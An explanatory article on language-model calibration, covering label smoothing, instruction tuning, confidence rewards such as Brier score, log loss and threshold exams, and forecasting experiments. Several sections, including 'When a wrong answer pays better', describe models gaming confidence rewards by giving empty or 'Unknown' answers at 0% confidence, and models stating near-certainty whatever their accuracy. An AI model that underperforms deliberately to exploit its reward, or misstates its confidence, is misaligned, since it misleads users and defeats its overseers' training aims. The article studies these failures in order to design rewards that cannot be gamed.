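Training these networks to understate their confidence improves calibration because they do much better on their training data than on new data. The CIFAR-100 network got nearly all its training photos right but only about 72% of new ones. Label smoothing's limit of about 95% is too low for the training photos, but it also lowers confidence on new photos, where ordinary training had left it far too high. The best smoothing rate therefore depends on the difference in accuracy between training data and new data, and developers have to find it by trial. Müller and colleagues used 0.05 for CIFAR-100 and 0.1 for the other two tasks.

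Smoothing improved calibration without improving the probabilities overall. In translation, the smoothed model had a worse log loss than the ordinary one at every temperature the researchers applied to them. One drawback is that uniform smoothing gives every wrong label the same target. Müller and colleagues found that an ordinary network's internal activity reflected how much a photo of a poodle resembled a tench, a kind of fish, and that smoothing almost erased this information.

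An experiment with distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to copy the probabilities of a larger "teacher", confirmed this loss of information. On handwritten digits, a teacher trained with smoothing made fewer errors than one trained with dropout, another method against overfitting (0.59% against 0.67%). But its student made more errors than the other teacher's student (0.91% against 0.74%). For a question about boiling water on Everest, uniform smoothing would give "71", which is nearly right, the same target probability as "banana".

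### Calibration before and after instruction tuning

Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on example conversations, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six open models before and after instruction tuning on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They calculated ECE from the token probabilities of the four answer letters. The pretrained models' average ECE was about 0.06. After tuning, it was 0.19 with the same plain prompt and 0.22 with the chat format assistants normally use. Tuning alone raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports a larger change on MMLU-Pro, a harder exam. The ECE of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, rose from 0.04 to 0.48, while its accuracy fell from 49.4%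 to 47.8%.

Stated confidence also became less well calibrated. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for a percentage, the average ECE rose from 0.39 before tuning to 0.61 after it with the chat format. These figures are high partly because the researchers asked about all four options in turn, so a model that expresses confidence in whatever answer it sees does badly. Their result agrees with that of Zhang and colleagues but conflicts with that of Terranova and colleagues, who found stated confidence better calibrated after tuning.

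*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) blames the decline on developers who optimize for accuracy and don't measure calibration. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) traced it more specifically to tuning data, much of which repeats what the model already knows. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on equal-sized sets of science questions and varied the share it could already answer. Calibration got worse as that share rose. Accuracy and confidence rose together when all the questions were unfamiliar, but when all were familiar, accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while confidence kept climbing.

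### How much smoothing restores

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned three open models on three sets of instructions, with and without smoothing at a rate of 0.1. The table gives each model's ECE on MMLU without smoothing and then with it:

| Tuning data | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.134 → 0.094 | 0.113 → 0.073 | 0.343 → 0.125 |
| Tulu 3 | 0.096 → 0.028 | 0.050 → 0.012 | 0.341 → 0.020 |
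| OpenHermes | 0.071 → 0.014 | 0.038 → 0.016 | 0.353 → 0.016 |

Smoothing improved calibration in all nine cases and never changed accuracy by more than 1.1 percentage points. The effect on accuracy was also small in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), which tested five smoothing rates on a software tool-use task and found gains of at most about three points and some losses.

The limit of 90% on the right token can't by itself explain the improvement on MMLU. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the smoothed target makes the right letter 1,152,001 times as probable as each wrong letter. The right letter gets 99.9997% when the probabilities of the four letters are rescaled to add up to 1, so a model that fully reached the target could still be almost certain of its answers. A likely explanation is that fine-tuning stops long before the model reaches the target. Smoothing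 quickly stops the right token's probability from rising much above 90%, but spreading the remaining 10% from plausible alternatives across the whole vocabulary takes longer, so much of it may stay on the other letters.

Huang and colleagues found that label smoothing clearly helped the version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, but helped the versions with 3 billion and 1 billion much less. They attribute this to how a model computes logits. The model summarizes the text so far in a list of D numbers, and multiplies this list by another list for each token. If all these numbers stay within fixed bounds, the logits can grow only in proportion to √D, which is smaller in small models. A large vocabulary also makes high confidence harder to reach. To give one token 99% when all the others are equal, a model needs a logit gap of 15.0 with 32,000 tokens and 17.0 with 256,000. Small models may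 therefore be unable to become overconfident, so smoothing, which can only lower confidence, would help them little.

The results for Gemma 2 2B don't fit this explanation well. It is small and has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, yet it was the most overconfident of the three models in the table and gained the most from smoothing. Huang and colleagues attribute this partly to softcapping, which limits the size of the model's logits. But a cap can only shrink logits, which should make overconfidence less likely.

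Smoothing also improves calibration in languages that the tuning data doesn't cover. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, tested models on a version of MMLU in 42 languages. In Yoruba, which wasn't in the tuning data, tuning raised confidence without raising accuracy. Across all the languages, tuning Llama 3.1 8B on OpenHermes raised its ECE from 0.023 to 0.071 without smoothing, but only to 0.032 with it. On a harder exam in 29 languages, with up to ten options per question, smoothing lowered the same model's ECE only from 0.159 to 0.153.

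Wang and colleagues smoothed only the examples that the model already knew, which they identified during training by their low log loss. On five sets of questions, ordinary fine-tuning of Llama 3 8B gave an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.095 and 0.205, and selective smoothing lowered this to between 0.020 and 0.089 without reducing accuracy. Smoothing every example, or a random selection of the same size, did reduce accuracy, because the model learned less from the unfamiliar examples. Selective smoothing was less effective on new subjects. After fine-tuning on science questions, the ECE on psychology questions was 0.148 with selective smoothing and 0.234 with ordinary fine-tuning.

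Label smoothing lowers confidence on the training questions that the model has most reason to be sure about, so it isn't an application of Cromwell's rule. It improves calibration because the model's confidence on those questions carries over to new ones, which it answers correctly only 80% to 90% of the time.

### Does smoothing change what an assistant says about its confidence?

In theory, smoothing the token targets need not change a model's answers. Smoothing multiplies every token's target probability by 1 − e, where e is the smoothing strength, and adds the same amount to each, so the most probable token stays the most probable. If one model matches the ordinary targets exactly, another matches the smoothed targets exactly, and both always choose the most probable token, they will write the same text, including any "definitely" or "100%".

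Even with random sampling, label smoothing does little to make an assistant state less certainty. Suppose the fine-tuning examples always state "100%" after a certain kind of question. With a smoothing rate of 0.1, the target for "100" is 0.9, and the other 0.1 is spread evenly over the whole vocabulary, so "95" gets no more of it than "banana". A model that reached this target would write a stray token about one time in ten, and a 20-token answer would have an 88% chance of containing at least one. Top-p sampling at a level of 0.9 would prevent this by dropping the least probable tokens, but it would keep only "100", so the assistant would claim certainty every time.

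In practice, fine-tuning stops before the model reaches its target, so smoothing could still indirectly affect the confidence an assistant states. It might, for example, preserve more of the variety in wording that the model learned in pretraining. None of these smoothing experiments tested this, because they measured answer probabilities rather than stated confidence. In the multilingual study, Huang and colleagues write that it remains poorly understood whether a model's stated confidence reflects its true confidence.

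There are reasons to doubt that the effect would be large. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that simple formulas applied to a model's internal activity partly separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8, while the model's stated confidence on the same questions did hardly better than chance. Stated confidence also depends on the chat format. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models the same answers either as their own or as the user's. When the answers appeared as their own, the models' stated percentages were 18 points higher on average, and their confidence in words, converted to numbers, was 27 points higher.

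Training the stated confidence directly has a clearer effect than label smoothing. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), a model trained this way went from stating high confidence in its wrong answers to stating low confidence in most of them. Its internal activity suggested that the training had mainly changed how it expressed a signal it already had. ConfTuner, Li and colleagues' loss for the number tokens, also compares the stated confidence with whether the answer is right. Label smoothing does not, so it sets the same target for "100" after a wrong answer as after a right one.

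## What happens when an assistant is rewarded for the confidence it states?

A reward for correctness alone doesn't depend on stated confidence, so a model trained on it loses no reward by claiming certainty. Damani and colleagues used this reward to train the open model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which usually require combining facts from two paragraphs. When they asked the trained model for its confidence, it nearly always gave a figure between 0.9 and 1.0.

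The model's scores were the same as if it had stated 100% confidence in every answer. It answered 63.0% of the test questions correctly, and its expected calibration error (ECE) and Brier score were both 0.37, exactly what constant certainty would produce at that accuracy. Its AUROC was 0.50, also the value for constant certainty, which means its stated confidence was useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. On six other question sets, it answered 53.9% correctly on average, and its ECE and Brier score were both 0.46, which again fits constant certainty.

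The model was already overconfident before it was trained with the correctness reward. Its ECE on HotpotQA was higher then, at 0.53, and fell mainly because accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. On the other question sets, accuracy hardly changed and the ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. The model hadn't stated any confidence during this training, so the increase must be a side effect of learning to answer.

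### Adding the Brier score to the reward

Damani and colleagues' remedy is to subtract the Brier score from the correctness reward. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

c − (q − c)²

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | −1 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

A model trained on this reward writes its reasoning and its answer, then a short analysis of what might be wrong, and finally a confidence figure. The results for Qwen2.5-7B were:

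| | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on six other sets | ECE on six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness minus Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The combined reward almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. On unfamiliar questions, it halved the error to an ECE of 0.21, which is still large. When the researchers sampled several different answers to the same unfamiliar question, the model's confidence in them often added up to more than 100%, although only one could be right.

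Training on mathematics problems gave similar results, with an ECE of 0.10 instead of 0.26 and accuracy of 72.7% instead of 72.9%. But the benefit varied between models. On HotpotQA, the combined reward gave an ECE of 0.09 instead of 0.38 for OLMo-2-7B, but 0.23 instead of 0.36 for Qwen3-8B.

Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward rather than from the written analysis, which makes the model look for its own mistakes. When Damani and colleagues told the model trained on the combined reward to skip the analysis, its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09. Asking the model trained on correctness alone to write an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

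### When a wrong answer pays better

A model can easily be perfectly calibrated by writing nonsense and stating 0% confidence in it. If the Brier score is the only reward, this is also the best strategy. A model that accurately states its probability p of being right gets −p(1 − p) on average, while nonsense at 0% gets 0, the highest possible reward. Damani and colleagues continued training the model they had brought to 63% accuracy, now on the Brier score alone. It soon gave empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero.

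A correctness reward can prevent this if it is large enough. With the combined reward, an honest model gets on average

p − p(1 − p) = p²

This rises with p, so the model always gains by giving the answer that is most likely to be right. If log loss replaces the Brier score, the average becomes

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

which is p minus the entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. Entropy is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 0.69 at p = 0.5.

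| Chance that the best answer is right | Average reward with Brier | Average reward with log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.06 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 65% | 0.42 | 0.003 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% earns a reward of 0 under both rules, as the first row shows. Under log loss, that is a higher expected reward than an honest attempt earns whenever the best answer has less than about a 64.8% chance of being right. For example, a model that is 60% sure of the temperature at which water boils on Everest would earn more on average by answering "banana" with 0% confidence.

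We can find the general condition by looking at how the honest reward changes with p. Let b be the reward for a right answer, and let R(q) and W(q) be the losses for stating confidence q in a right and a wrong answer. An honest model gets

V(p) = bp − pR(p) − (1 − p)W(p)

If p rises slightly, the model is right a little more often and also states a slightly higher confidence. The change in its stated confidence has no effect to first order, because an honest report already minimizes the average loss. That leaves only the effect of being right more often, so the slope of V is

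b − [R(p) − W(p)]

Better answers always pay if this slope is never negative. Under a proper rule, R falls and W rises as confidence increases, so the bracket is largest at p = 0, and the condition is

b ≥ R(0) − W(0)

In words, a right answer given with 0% confidence must receive at least as much reward as a wrong answer given with 0% confidence. For the Brier score, the right-hand side is 1 − 0 = 1, so a correctness reward of 1 is just enough. For log loss, it is infinite, so no correctness reward is enough. Damani and colleagues reach the same condition, although their printed proof is missing a minus sign.

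One test of the prediction was a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from a set of five options with unknown probabilities, then had to predict the next draw and state its confidence. The instructions also allowed it to answer "−1" with a confidence of 0 if it was really unsure. After training with the Brier version, the model predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly and had an ECE of 0.02. After training with the log version, it answered "−1" almost every time, which resulted in perfect calibration but an accuracy of 0.

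Giving up may well have been the best strategy on every question in this game. The clearest evidence the model could see was the same option coming up in all five draws. If all sets of probabilities are equally likely at the start, Laplace's rule of succession gives that option a probability of (5 + 1)/(5 + 5), or 60%, on the next draw, which is still below 64.8%.

The same log reward didn't cause a collapse on HotpotQA. The model reached 59.5% accuracy with an ECE of 0.07, both slightly worse than with the Brier version. It must still have had an incentive to give up, because two-thirds of the training questions were missing one or both of the relevant paragraphs. One likely explanation is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the model actually writes. The guessing game's instructions described the loophole, but on HotpotQA the model had to find it by chance among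 the 32 responses sampled for each question.

### How large the calibration penalty can be

Damani and colleagues suggested that such collapses might not happen on many real question sets. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, found several where they did. They also worked out which rewards avoid the problem, without assuming a fixed reward for correct answers.

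Let f(q) be the total reward for a right answer with stated confidence q, and g(q) the total reward for a wrong one. For honesty to be the best policy, a small change in the report must make no difference at q = p, which requires

p f′(p) + (1 − p) g′(p) = 0

Higher confidence must also never lower the reward for a right answer or raise the reward for a wrong one. Finally, f must be at least as large as g when confidence is close to 0, as derived above. Tan and colleagues prove that a reward that meets all these requirements can't be gamed in this way, and that any reward that fails one of them either rewards a dishonest report more than an honest one or sometimes rewards a worse answer more than a better one. A plain correctness reward meets them all, but only because it doesn't depend on the confidence the model states.

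For their main experiments, they trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a smaller model than Damani and colleagues used, on two sets of mathematics problems and two versions of HotpotQA. One of their rewards subtracts twice the Brier score from the correctness reward. A model that honestly states its probability p of being correct then gets 2p² − p on average, which is below 0 when p is below 50%. Another reward multiplies log loss by 1/ln 202, or about 0.19.

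The model states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. The reward treats "0" as a probability of 1/202, "100" as 201/202, and the rest as evenly spaced in between. A right answer with a confidence of "0" therefore has a log loss of ln 202, which a multiplier of 1/ln 202 reduces to exactly 1, the size of the correctness reward. The scale also satisfies Cromwell's rule, since even "100" counts as only about 99.5%.

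The table gives accuracy on the easiest and hardest questions in DeepMath, one of the mathematics sets, and in a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs missing.

| Subtracted from the correctness reward | Giving up pays if p is below | DeepMath, easy and hard | Altered HotpotQA, easy and hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | never | 53.1%, 41.9% | 62.7%, 21.0% |
| Brier score | never | 51.1%, 39.8% | 63.2%, 20.3% |
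| Twice the Brier score | 50% | 0.0%, 0.0% | 53.0%, 9.6% |
| Log loss | 64.8% | 0.0%, 0.0% | 20.2%, 2.0% |
| 0.19 × log loss | never | 53.3%, 42.6% | 62.7%, 20.9% |

The results on altered HotpotQA closely match the theory. Doubling the weight of the Brier score cut accuracy by about a sixth on the easy questions and by more than half on the hard ones, where the model's best answer more often has less than a 50% chance of being correct. Log loss has a higher threshold and reduced accuracy more. In some cases the model wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

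Some users would prefer "Unknown" to an answer that is probably wrong. But on DeepMath the models also answered "Unknown" on problems they could have solved, which lowered their reward. A model that answered only the problems it was sure of would have scored nearly 1 point on each, while one that always answers "Unknown" scores nothing. Training probably couldn't recover the better strategy, because once every sampled response is "Unknown", they all get the same reward.

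An incentive to give up doesn't always make accuracy collapse. On BigMath, the other mathematics set, the model trained on correctness alone solved only 32.3% of the hard problems, so giving up should often have brought a higher reward. Accuracy on those problems was still 31.9% with the doubled Brier score and 27.5% with log loss. Tan and colleagues leave open what determines whether a model learns to exploit this incentive.

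Whether accuracy collapses depends on how large the penalty is compared with the correctness reward. Even a bounded penalty can be too large. The doubled Brier score never exceeds 2 but still wiped out accuracy on DeepMath. Clipping log loss at 0.001 and 0.999 makes it bounded too, but a right answer given with 0% confidence would still incur a penalty of 6.9, so the correctness reward would have to be at least that large.

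This requirement limits how heavily a reward can punish false certainty. Log loss and the Brier score are symmetric, so they penalize saying "100%" about a wrong answer as much as saying "0%" about a right one. The correctness reward must be large enough to offset the second penalty, so it also limits the first. Under any symmetric rule that can't be gamed, the penalty for a wrong answer given with complete certainty therefore can't exceed the reward for a right answer. Tan and colleagues' reduced log loss is at this limit. It deducts 1 point for a wrong answer at "100", about the same as the Brier score. It keeps some of log loss's sensitivity near the top of the scale, since it deducts only 0.79 for a wrong answer at "99", compared with 0.97 under the Brier score.

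### Training only the confidence

One way to use a larger penalty is to train only the stated confidence, not the answer. In Rewarding Doubt, Bani-Harouni and colleagues have the model answer a question, then treat that answer as fixed while the model states its confidence in a separate step. The reward, a clipped log loss, affects only the tokens of the confidence figure. The model can't gain reward by writing a worse answer, so the training needs no correctness reward.

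They trained Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Its ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023 and its AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, while its accuracy stayed at 63.1%. The same network produces the answers and the confidence figures, so training it to state confidence could have made its answers worse. But when the researchers repeated the experiment with four other models, accuracy changed by less than two percentage points in each. The ECE fell in all four, to between 0.026 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.148 for Qwen 2.5 3B.

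The model trained on trivia was also much better calibrated on medical exam questions, with an ECE of 0.115 instead of 0.448. On common-sense questions, the ECE didn't improve (0.293 against 0.282), but right answers tended to get higher confidence than before.

Damani and colleagues tried a similar method with the Brier score. They started from their correctness-trained model and rewarded only the analysis and the stated confidence. This prevented the collapse to zero and gave 62.0% accuracy with an ECE of 0.08. Training the answers and the confidence together had given an ECE of 0.03 and separated right answers from wrong ones much better, with an AUROC of 0.69 against 0.53. The researchers suggest that the correctness-trained model may have been a poor starting point, or that learning to answer and learning to judge the answers may help each other.

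ConfTuner, Li and colleagues' method, also leaves the answer alone but uses fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. After the model has answered, ConfTuner takes the model's token probabilities for the numbers from 0 to 100 and rescales them to add up to 1. It then computes each number's Brier score and averages these scores, weighted by the probabilities.

For the earlier model that wrote "100", "95" or "90" with probabilities of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, a wrong answer about Everest gives a loss of

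0.6 × 1² + 0.25 × 0.95² + 0.15 × 0.9² = 0.947

If the answer is right, the loss is only 0.002. After a wrong answer, training moves probability from "100" towards the lower numbers. Reinforcement learning could not do this until the model happened to write a lower number, but this loss includes every number at once. Training can still be slow, because the push towards a number is proportional to the number's current probability.

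Li and colleagues trained three models on HotpotQA and tested them on that set and four others:

| Model | HotpotQA ECE before | HotpotQA ECE after | Average over five sets before | Average over five sets after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.480 | 0.041 | 0.277 | 0.108 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.677 | 0.103 | 0.439 | 0.188 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.631 | 0.421 | 0.378 | 0.287 |

The Qwen model remained badly calibrated even on the kind of question it was trained on. A strictly correct incentive therefore does not guarantee good calibration, and the starting model makes a large difference.

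ConfTuner trained models to state their confidence as a percentage, but the models were also tested on rating it as "high", "medium" or "low". Their ratings separated right answers from wrong ones better than the original models' ratings did. This is some evidence that training on percentages can carry over to verbal certainty, at least when the user asks for a rating.

### An exam with a stated threshold

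Kalai and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) propose a different remedy. They would score answers like an exam that deducts points for wrong answers, and give the model a threshold t in advance for how sure it should be before answering. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

A model whose answer is right with probability p gets on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

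The expected score from answering is 0 when p, the model's chance of being right, equals the threshold t, and positive when p is larger, so the model should answer exactly when p is above t. The penalty is the threshold expressed as odds, so a wrong answer loses 1 point at a threshold of 50% and 99 points at 99%.

An ordinary correctness reward corresponds to a threshold of 0, because a wrong answer scores no worse than abstaining. A single fixed threshold above 0 discourages guessing but teaches the model little about degrees of confidence. Damani and colleagues trained a model with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.5 for abstaining. This sets the threshold at 50%, so the model only had to learn whether its chance of being right was above one half. When they later made it answer every question and state its confidence, its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA was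 0.31, not much better than the 0.37 from training on correctness alone.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried to teach a model all the thresholds at once. For each mathematics problem they drew a random threshold between 0 and 1, put the exam rule in the prompt and rewarded the model by that rule. This didn't work, because the model, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, refused about equally often whatever the threshold was. It refused too many problems at a threshold of 0, where a wrong answer carries no penalty, and still gave some wrong answers at a threshold of 1.

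Wu and colleagues blame the noise that the random thresholds add to training. The size of the penalties probably made this worse. One problem in a hundred has a threshold above 0.99, where a single mistake loses more than 99 points, and the average penalty over all thresholds is infinite.

### From thresholds to a reward for stated confidence

In their second approach, the model states its confidence and the thresholds are applied afterwards. A model that states confidence q is treated as answering in every exam whose threshold is below q and saying "I don't know" in every exam whose threshold is above it. The reward is the average score over all the exams, with every threshold equally likely.

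With Kalai and colleagues' stakes, this gives

right answer: ∫ 1 dt, from 0 to q = q

wrong answer: −∫ t/(1 − t) dt, from 0 to q = q + ln(1 − q)

As the stated confidence q approaches 1, the logarithm goes to minus infinity, so the penalty for false certainty has no limit. Stating "100%" commits the model to answering in every exam, including those that deduct thousands of points for a mistake.

The stakes can be changed without moving the thresholds. Multiplying all the points in an exam by the same positive number doesn't affect when it is worth answering. If we multiply by 2(1 − t), a right answer earns 2(1 − t), a wrong one loses 2t and "I don't know" still earns 0. The averages become

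right answer: ∫ 2(1 − t) dt, from 0 to q = 1 − (1 − q)²

wrong answer: −∫ 2t dt, from 0 to q = −q²

This is Damani and colleagues' reward, correctness minus the Brier score. Wu and colleagues reach the same reward with stakes of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for abstaining. These are the stakes above with 2t − 1 added to each, and that addition averages to zero over the thresholds.

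The two sets of stakes recommend the same decision in each exam, but they punish false certainty very differently:

| Stated confidence in a wrong answer | Points lost, Kalai and colleagues' stakes | Points lost, rescaled stakes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.40 | 0.81 |
| 99% | 3.62 | 0.98 |
| 99.99% | 8.21 | 0.9998 |
| 100% | infinite | 1 |

The difference comes from how much each exam counts. The original stakes grow as the threshold approaches 1, while the rescaled gain and loss always add up to 2. Among the people deciding whether to eat a mushroom, the original stakes give those with threshold t a weight of 1/(1 − t). Near certainty, this is almost the same as the weight 1/(t(1 − t)) that produces log loss. Near 0, log loss gives thresholds far more weight than the exam rule does.

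That missing weight stops the model from gaining by giving up. Log loss gives an infinite penalty for stating 0% confidence in a right answer, and no correctness reward can offset it. Under the averaged exam rule, a right answer at 0% confidence scores 0, the same as a wrong one, so the last of Tan and colleagues' conditions holds. The rule avoids the cap on symmetric penalties because it is asymmetric. The penalty for false certainty can be any size, but a model that doubts a right answer loses at most the 1 point it would have earned.

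Tan and colleagues prove that any smooth reward that meets their conditions is a weighted average of threshold exams, possibly with a fixed amount added for right answers and another, no larger, for wrong ones. A developer who wants a reward that can't be gamed can start by choosing how much weight to give each threshold. To discourage false claims of certainty, they would put more weight on thresholds close to 1.

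### How the averaged rewards performed

Wu and colleagues tested two averages on their 4-billion-parameter model. One uses equal weights with the rescaled stakes, which gives correctness minus the Brier score. The other gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1 but cuts off the extremes, which gives a reduced and clipped log loss like Tan and colleagues'. They evaluated the model on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, and measured calibration with a smoothed version of ECE.

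| Training | Accuracy | Smoothed ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 29.1% | 0.632 |
| Correctness reward | 36.1% | 0.560 |
| Correctness minus Brier | 39.5% | 0.177 |
| Reduced, clipped log loss | 36.4% | 0.174 |

Both rewards cut the calibration error by more than two-thirds compared with the correctness reward and didn't lower accuracy. With only 100 problems, the three-point difference in accuracy between the two could easily be due to chance.

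Calibration learned from mathematics carried over only partly to factual questions. Wu and colleagues tested the model trained with the Brier version on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. Its smoothed ECE was 0.459, compared with 0.821 for the original model. The Brier-trained model got only about 6% of the questions right, so nearly all of its calibration error must be overconfidence.

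Tan and colleagues tested the average with Kalai and colleagues' original stakes. On their confidence scale, a wrong answer at "100" loses 4.3 points, so it takes more than four right answers to offset it. On three of the four question sets, accuracy was at most 2.5 percentage points lower than with the correctness reward. But on DeepMath, the model solved 33.1% of the easy problems, compared with 53.1% under the correctness reward and 51.1% under correctness minus Brier. The reward meets all the conditions, so the model had nothing to gain by answering badly, but the large penalties may have made training less stable.

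## Do models trained on different scoring rules use the ends of the scale differently?

Forecasting is a good setting for comparing scoring rules because the model's whole answer is the probability that an event will happen. The model can't improve its calibration score by giving a deliberately wrong answer, so researchers can train it on log loss without a correctness reward. Turtel and colleagues trained forecasting models this way in August 2026 with five strictly proper scores.

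### Five scores, one model

Five copies of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, were each trained with a different scoring rule, using the same settings and number of training steps. All five trained on the same 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events, such as whether US consumer prices would be at least 4% higher in March 2026 than a year earlier. For each question, the model read summaries of earlier news articles, reasoned about them and wrote a probability. Each copy then answered 965 new questions five times. The answer was yes for 28.5% of the new questions.

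Two of the five scores belong to the beta family, which weights decision thresholds by a beta distribution. Beta(2,8) favours low thresholds, with 23% of its weight below 10% and almost none above 90%. It penalises a wrong "0%" four times as heavily as a wrong "100%". Beta(8,8) concentrates its weight around 50%, with less than 0.01% outside the 10% to 90% range, so reports of 90% and 99.9% score almost the same.

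| Score used in training | Brier score | Log loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.513 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.519 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.527 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.522 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.554 | 0.095 |
| None (original model) | 0.1861 | 0.559 | 0.110 |

Answering 28.5% to every question would give a baseline Brier score of 0.204 and a log loss of 0.598. The log-trained and Brier-trained models each did best on their own measure, but only by a little. The model trained on Beta(8,8) achieved about 60% of the best improvement in Brier score but only about 10% of the best improvement in log loss, as one would expect from a model that had learned little about the ends of the scale. These results come from a single training run, so chance may have played a part.

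All five trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the original model. Since only 27% of the training events happened, much of this shift probably corrected forecasts that had been too high. Turtel and colleagues show the forecasts as histograms and don't count how many were close to 0 or 1, so we can't tell whether any scoring rule produced more extreme forecasts than another.

### Similar scores from different mistakes

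They also used a statistical model to divide each improvement in Brier score into parts due to bias, noise and information. Bias is a tendency to forecast too high or too low overall. Noise is variation in the forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome, and information is variation that is related to it. The figures are percentages of the original model's Brier score, and positive numbers are improvements.

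| Score used in training | Less bias | Less noise | More information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 0.4 | 3.7 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | −0.4 | 2.2 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | −1.6 | 3.7 |

Training with log loss made the forecasts more consistent, while training with the Brier score made them more informative. Someone who asks for a single forecast might prefer the log-trained model, but someone who can combine several forecasts can average out much of the Brier-trained model's noise. The extra information may come from longer answers rather than directly from the scoring rule. The Brier-trained model wrote an average of 1,089 tokens per answer, compared with 454 for the log-trained model. The Beta(8,8) model gained about as much information as the Brier-trained one and wrote an average of 2,692.

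To see how much depends on chance, Turtel and colleagues trained three models on each of the two main scores:

| | Log-trained: three runs | Mean | Brier-trained: three runs | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.034, 0.031, 0.063 | 0.043 | 0.073, 0.059, 0.065 | 0.066 |
| Brier score | 0.1638, 0.1644, 0.1670 | 0.1651 | 0.1682, 0.1669, 0.1635 | 0.1662 |
| Log loss | 0.510, 0.510, 0.518 | 0.513 | 0.526, 0.527, 0.520 | 0.524 |

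The difference between informative and consistent forecasts appeared again. The log-trained models were better calibrated on average, although the worst of them had a higher expected calibration error than the best Brier-trained model. The two groups' Brier scores were almost equal.

Every log-trained model had a lower log loss than every Brier-trained model, and the gap between the average log losses was about ten times the gap in Brier score. A small calibration error at around 30% would raise log loss only about 2.4 times as much as the Brier score. That ratio is larger near 0 and 1, so the Brier-trained models may have made more of their mistakes there. This evidence is weak, though, because eight wrong forecasts at 99.9% would raise the average log loss over 4,825 forecasts by as much as the whole gap.

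Turtel and colleagues clipped forecasts at 0.001 and 0.999, so a wrong forecast of 99.9999% received the same penalty as one of 99.9%. Their experiment therefore did not cover the range where log loss and the Brier score differ most.

### A training step that pushes forecasts towards certainty

ALPHABET, an October 2026 forecasting project by Ye and colleagues, used a harder task. The model had to search an archive of dated news articles for evidence and forecast each event on several dates before it was decided. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, on 1,028 events from the betting site Polymarket, with the Brier score as the reward. Most events had more than two possible outcomes, so they summed the score over all of an event's outcomes.

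On 230 new events, training lowered the Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 and raised accuracy from 41.6% to 50.5%. Giving every outcome the same probability would have scored 0.771. On a second set of questions, the Brier score fell from 0.612 to 0.528. Most of the gain came from turning evidence into better probabilities. When both models read the same articles, the trained model's Brier score was about 0.06 lower than the original's. Giving a model the articles that the trained model had found lowered its score by only 0.011 to 0.016.

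A shorter experiment compared training on the Brier score with training on a log score that had a floor of 0.001. The Brier-trained model did slightly better on both measures, with a Brier score of 0.673 against 0.687 and a log loss of 1.515 against 1.542. Turtel and colleagues found the opposite for log loss. However, the log-trained model also gave ten more unreadable answers out of 3,188, and these received the worst possible score, which accounts for more than half of the difference in log loss.

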